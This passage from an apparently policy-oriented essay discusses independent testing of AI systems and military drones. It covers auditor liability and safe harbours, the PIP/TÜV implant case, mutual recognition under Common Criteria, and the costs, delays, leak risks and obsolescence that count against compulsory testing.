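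Brundage and colleagues therefore propose safe harbours, legal protections for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. The protection has to be conditional so that third parties harmed by a careless test can still be compensated.

A tester can also cause harm by approving a bad product. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved its quality system. TÜV visited by appointment and maintained that testing the implants wasn't its job. French appeal courts found in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent. Such liability gives a tester a reason to examine the product itself, but unlimited liability would drive small testers away or make them certify very little. A certificate that states exactly what the tester checked, and on which version, would help the tester and the buyer.

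### Accepting another country's results

Vendors that sell to many countries don't want to go through a different version of the same test in each one. More than 30 countries have joined the Common Criteria arrangement, under which they accept one another's security certificates for products such as firewalls and smart cards. Since 2014, members have generally had to accept foreign certificates only up to the second of seven assurance levels, unless the product was tested against jointly agreed requirements.

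AI testing would probably develop in the same way. A government can accept a foreign laboratory's score on a fixed set of questions because its own staff can repeat part of the test. It will be slower to accept a foreign auditor's judgement that a company's internal safeguards work, since that judgement depends on records the government can't see. The EU's AI Act already lets approval bodies from outside the EU do official assessments, but only if their country has an agreement with the EU.

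Some results also depend on where the test takes place. India could accept a British measurement of how often a drone's vision model recognises trucks, but it would still need its own test flights in the Himalayas. Governments will trust each other less on export controls. The American chip rule accepts only laboratories headquartered in the United States, and China would be unlikely to let an American laboratory decide which Chinese models are too dangerous to export.

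### The case against compulsory testing

Opponents of compulsory independent testing can argue that it takes too long. An army under attack may lose more by waiting three months for a drone than by fielding one that misses more often than advertised, because soldiers will discover the faults within days and the maker can fix them. Common Criteria evaluations can take a year or more, and by then a drone maker may have changed the radio, camera and software.

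Testing also takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If a full set of trials costs $500,000, that is less than 1% of revenue for a company that sells 14,000 drones at $5,000 each, but half of revenue for a company that sells 200 at the same price. Compulsory tests could therefore protect established arms makers from the newcomers most likely to have a better product.

Each outside tester is another place from which secrets can leak. A laboratory that tested every leading model would hold details of all their weaknesses, which would make it a target for spies. AISI had government backing and expert staff, yet one of its tests still accidentally reached the real internet.

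The tests may also be out of date by the time they are ready. Brundage and colleagues, who favour auditing, acknowledge that changes to a system can make an audit misleading within days or weeks. METR's hardest ready-made tasks couldn't put an upper limit on Mythos 5's capabilities. A compulsory test changes even more slowly, because officials have to agree on each revision, and vendors will train their products to pass it. The certificate could then do harm by leading buyers to stop asking questions.

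These are strong arguments against testing every product in full before sale, but weaker ones against requiring more testing when the stakes are higher. A buyer in a hurry can order a small batch and make the larger order depend on an independent test, so that soldiers get some drones while the testers work. The buyer can pay for the drones that small companies use up in trials, as the Pentagon did in its second fly-off. A certificate can cover one version and lapse when the vendor makes a major change, and cheap automatic checks can be run between full tests. Hardware attestation could eventually show that the tested version is still running.

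The objection about test quality applies equally to the figures vendors publish now, since vendors use many of the same benchmarks. An independent tester at least has no reason to choose the easiest ones.

The risk of leaks is harder to address. Sealed rooms, cleared staff and redacted reports reduce it, but each additional tester who knows how to jam a drone could tell the enemy. For the most sensitive weapons, governments will probably keep testing in-house, and allies who buy those weapons will have to negotiate access to the results or run their own trials.
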